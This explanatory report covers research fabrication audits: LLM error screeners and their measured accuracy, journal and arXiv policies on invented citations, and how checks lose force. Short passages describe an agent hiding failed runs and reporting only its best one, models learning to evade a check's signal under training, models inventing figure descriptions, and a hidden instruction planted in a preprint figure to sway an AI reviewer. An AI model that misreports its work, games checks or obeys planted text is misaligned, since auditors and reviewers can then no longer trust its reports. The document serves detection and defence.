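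Investigators reduce these risks by describing the anomaly without assigning a motive. An auditor might write, "Reference 12 gives pages 351–378 of volume 18, but the volume's contents page lists no such article." Writing "The authors invented reference 12" would go beyond the evidence. The auditor can then ask the authors for an explanation.

Taylor & Francis followed a similar procedure with an editorial by three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. At least nine of its 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher asked for details and retracted the editorial in November 2026 because the replies did not resolve its concerns. It did not need to establish how the false references got there.

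### Language models as error screeners

Several projects now use language models to look for errors in papers. One of the first, the Black Spatula Project, took its name from a study that overstated the danger of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study miscalculated a safety limit by a factor of ten, and other researchers showed that a model could find the mistake in seconds.

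By March 2025 the Black Spatula project had analysed about 500 papers. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that the project contacted authors privately, while a similar project, YesNoError, posted flags on its website, many before anyone had checked them. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that about 10% of Black Spatula's flags were false alarms, and that its founder called finding experts to check the flags the biggest bottleneck.

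Researchers have since measured such systems more carefully. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used 245 papers that authors had withdrawn because of a stated error. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker for published papers on AI, in which GPT-5 lists mistakes and then reviews the list. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older open-weight models on conference submissions.

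| Test | System | Errors found | Accuracy of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Abernethy | o3 | 48% of 245 real errors | About 30% right, as judged by two models |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 checker | 60% of 90 planted errors | 83% right, as judged by people |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 90% of 29 real mathematical errors | Not measured in this test |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral | 12% of 145 planted errors | Not measured |
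| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% of 100 planted errors | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Skepthical | 71% of 177 planted errors in astrophysics and 77% of 180 in machine learning | 3–4% clearly false |

The papers and errors differ too much for a ranking. Planted errors, particularly those a model wrote, may also be easier for models to find than natural ones, as Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*.

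The way people use a model also affects how many errors it finds. Google's tool divides a paper into sections and uses more computing time on the difficult ones. The same underlying model found only 55% of the 29 errors when Jayaram and colleagues simply gave it the whole paper. In Alharbi's test, one sentence telling the models to verify claims raised the detection rate from 12% to 22%. In half of the reviews based on text alone, the models made up descriptions of figures they had never received.

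False alarms are harder to measure because real papers contain errors that nobody planted. Zubeldia and colleagues ran each system on unaltered papers and used a panel of models and software to judge the flags. Given a short list of what to check, GPT-5.5 alone caught almost as many planted errors as Skepthical, but 17–21% of its flags were clearly false. Mathematics flags were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. The team judged these flags with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured Skepthical.

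Even an accurate error flag is weak evidence of fabrication. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers, and most of the mistakes were minor. If a checker flags nearly every honest paper, a flag barely changes the odds that a paper is fabricated. An auditor should use these checkers to find specific claims to check, not to separate sound papers from suspect ones.

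The systems are worst at detecting omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven of the errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. An agent that hides its failed runs makes the same kind of omission.

People make mistakes in this work as well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a comparison in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human audit.

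### When an invented citation is misconduct

In a March 2026 paper, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that invented citations in reviews and bibliometric studies are misconduct if they serve as data that directly support the findings, Naddaf and Quill report. In a review that combines 30 trials, for example, the trials are the data, so inventing one is much like inventing patients. An invented reference in the introduction to a laboratory study would not be misconduct by this standard, but Hosseini thinks the journal should still publish a correction.

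Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for the whole paper and retractions might make others check their references. Some researchers add that an author who cites a nonexistent paper clearly hasn't read it. That is usually a fair inference, but software can corrupt a reference to a paper the author did read.

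Another objection is that the role of a citation doesn't reveal the author's state of mind. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct includes an element of intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it occurred. Under the US rule, recklessness is enough to meet the intent requirement. This strengthens the case against a review author, who is supposed to read every included study and extract its results, and would notice in doing so that a study didn't exist.

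Much of the disagreement is about retraction. A journal can retract a paper without finding misconduct, since even an honest mistake can leave the conclusions unsupported. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, favours retraction when the invented references are central to the conclusions and correction when there are only one or two incidental ones. This seems the more proportionate policy, provided someone checks the rest of the paper before deciding that the references are incidental.

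### What conferences, arXiv and publishers do

Policies vary widely, and most leave room for judgement.

| Organisation | Response to invented references |
|---|---|
| ICLR, a machine-learning conference | Rejected 2026 submissions in which it confirmed them |
| arXiv | Suspends authors for a year if the evidence is "incontrovertible" |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws submissions, but may correct a published paper if the authors can document the cause and show that the rest is reliable |
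| Taylor & Francis | Returns manuscripts to authors, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of problem references or serious damage to the paper's integrity |
| Sage | Rejects the manuscript or asks for a revision |
| Wiley | May ask authors to clarify minor problems |
| PLOS | Does not automatically treat them as misconduct |

ICLR used GPTZero's software to screen more than 700,000 citations, and it flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, but the organisers wouldn't say how many of those manuscripts they rejected.

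arXiv's evidence can include comments that a model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Moderators must verify the evidence, and authors can appeal before a ban becomes final, TechSpot reports. The code of conduct makes every author responsible for all of a paper's contents, however they produced them, according to Research Information. arXiv can therefore act on unchecked output without proving an intent to deceive.

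The high standard of proof makes sense for such a severe penalty. If only one flag in four was right and arXiv suspended authors automatically, it would punish three innocent groups for every guilty one. But verification takes staff time, and experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale.

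Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with invented references by the time the *Lancet* team finished its audit, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

### When a model wrote the report

An auditor who finds a fabrication in a model's report can withhold the report or fix the system that produced it without deciding whether anyone committed misconduct. A false flag takes some time to recheck but doesn't damage an innocent author's reputation, so the auditor can reasonably withhold a claim on weaker evidence than a journal would need to accuse someone.

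Sometimes it is enough to remove a single value. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes how to find errors in materials data that software has collected from papers. In a simulated literature where every error was known, a model-based audit found 72% of the errors, and 84% of its flags were correct. Deleting everything it flagged would remove some correct values. That may be acceptable in a large database, but the report should list what was deleted, because deletions can bias the results if they affect some kinds of data more than others.

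Removing one bad claim doesn't fix its cause, and the same system may have made the same mistake in other reports. The auditor should check those reports, then ask the developer for a change that addresses the cause. For example, if an agent reports only its best run, software can add a count of all the runs to its report. The developer should then test the change on new tasks, since the agent might pass the old ones for reasons unrelated to the change.

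### How checks lose force

Once a check becomes routine, fabricators can produce work that passes it. Mo and colleagues warn that any single-layer screening system will become less effective over time for this reason. Training can also weaken a check without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model for passing a check, the model may learn to report honestly, or it may just learn to avoid the sign that the check looks for.

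Pattern checks lose the most value as fabricators adapt, because a fabricator can change the pattern without making the content any truer. Authors began to avoid "delve" soon after researchers linked it to ChatGPT, and some later GPT-4o datasets passed the forensic tests that had exposed earlier ones. Arithmetic checks hold up somewhat better, but a fabricator can pass them by calculating the statistics correctly from invented data.

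Authors can also try to influence a model that screens papers. Nick Brown, one of the developers of GRIM, found an instruction to give "a balanced but ultimately good review" hidden in a preprint's figure, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. Anyone who screens papers with a model should therefore first extract all the text and look for passages that a reader can't see.

Checks probably lose the least value when models adapt to them if they use records that the author or model doesn't control, such as the cited paper itself, public weather data, or logs that separate software wrote during a run. For example, a model generally has to cite a real work to pass a check that the work exists, so adapting to this check removes the made-up citation, although the real work may still not support the claim.

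Developers can slow the loss by keeping some checks out of training and replacing their test sets. Litvak published all 100 planted errors and acknowledged that this "kills" the benchmark's usefulness. He suggested that others could repeat the exercise with ten new papers.
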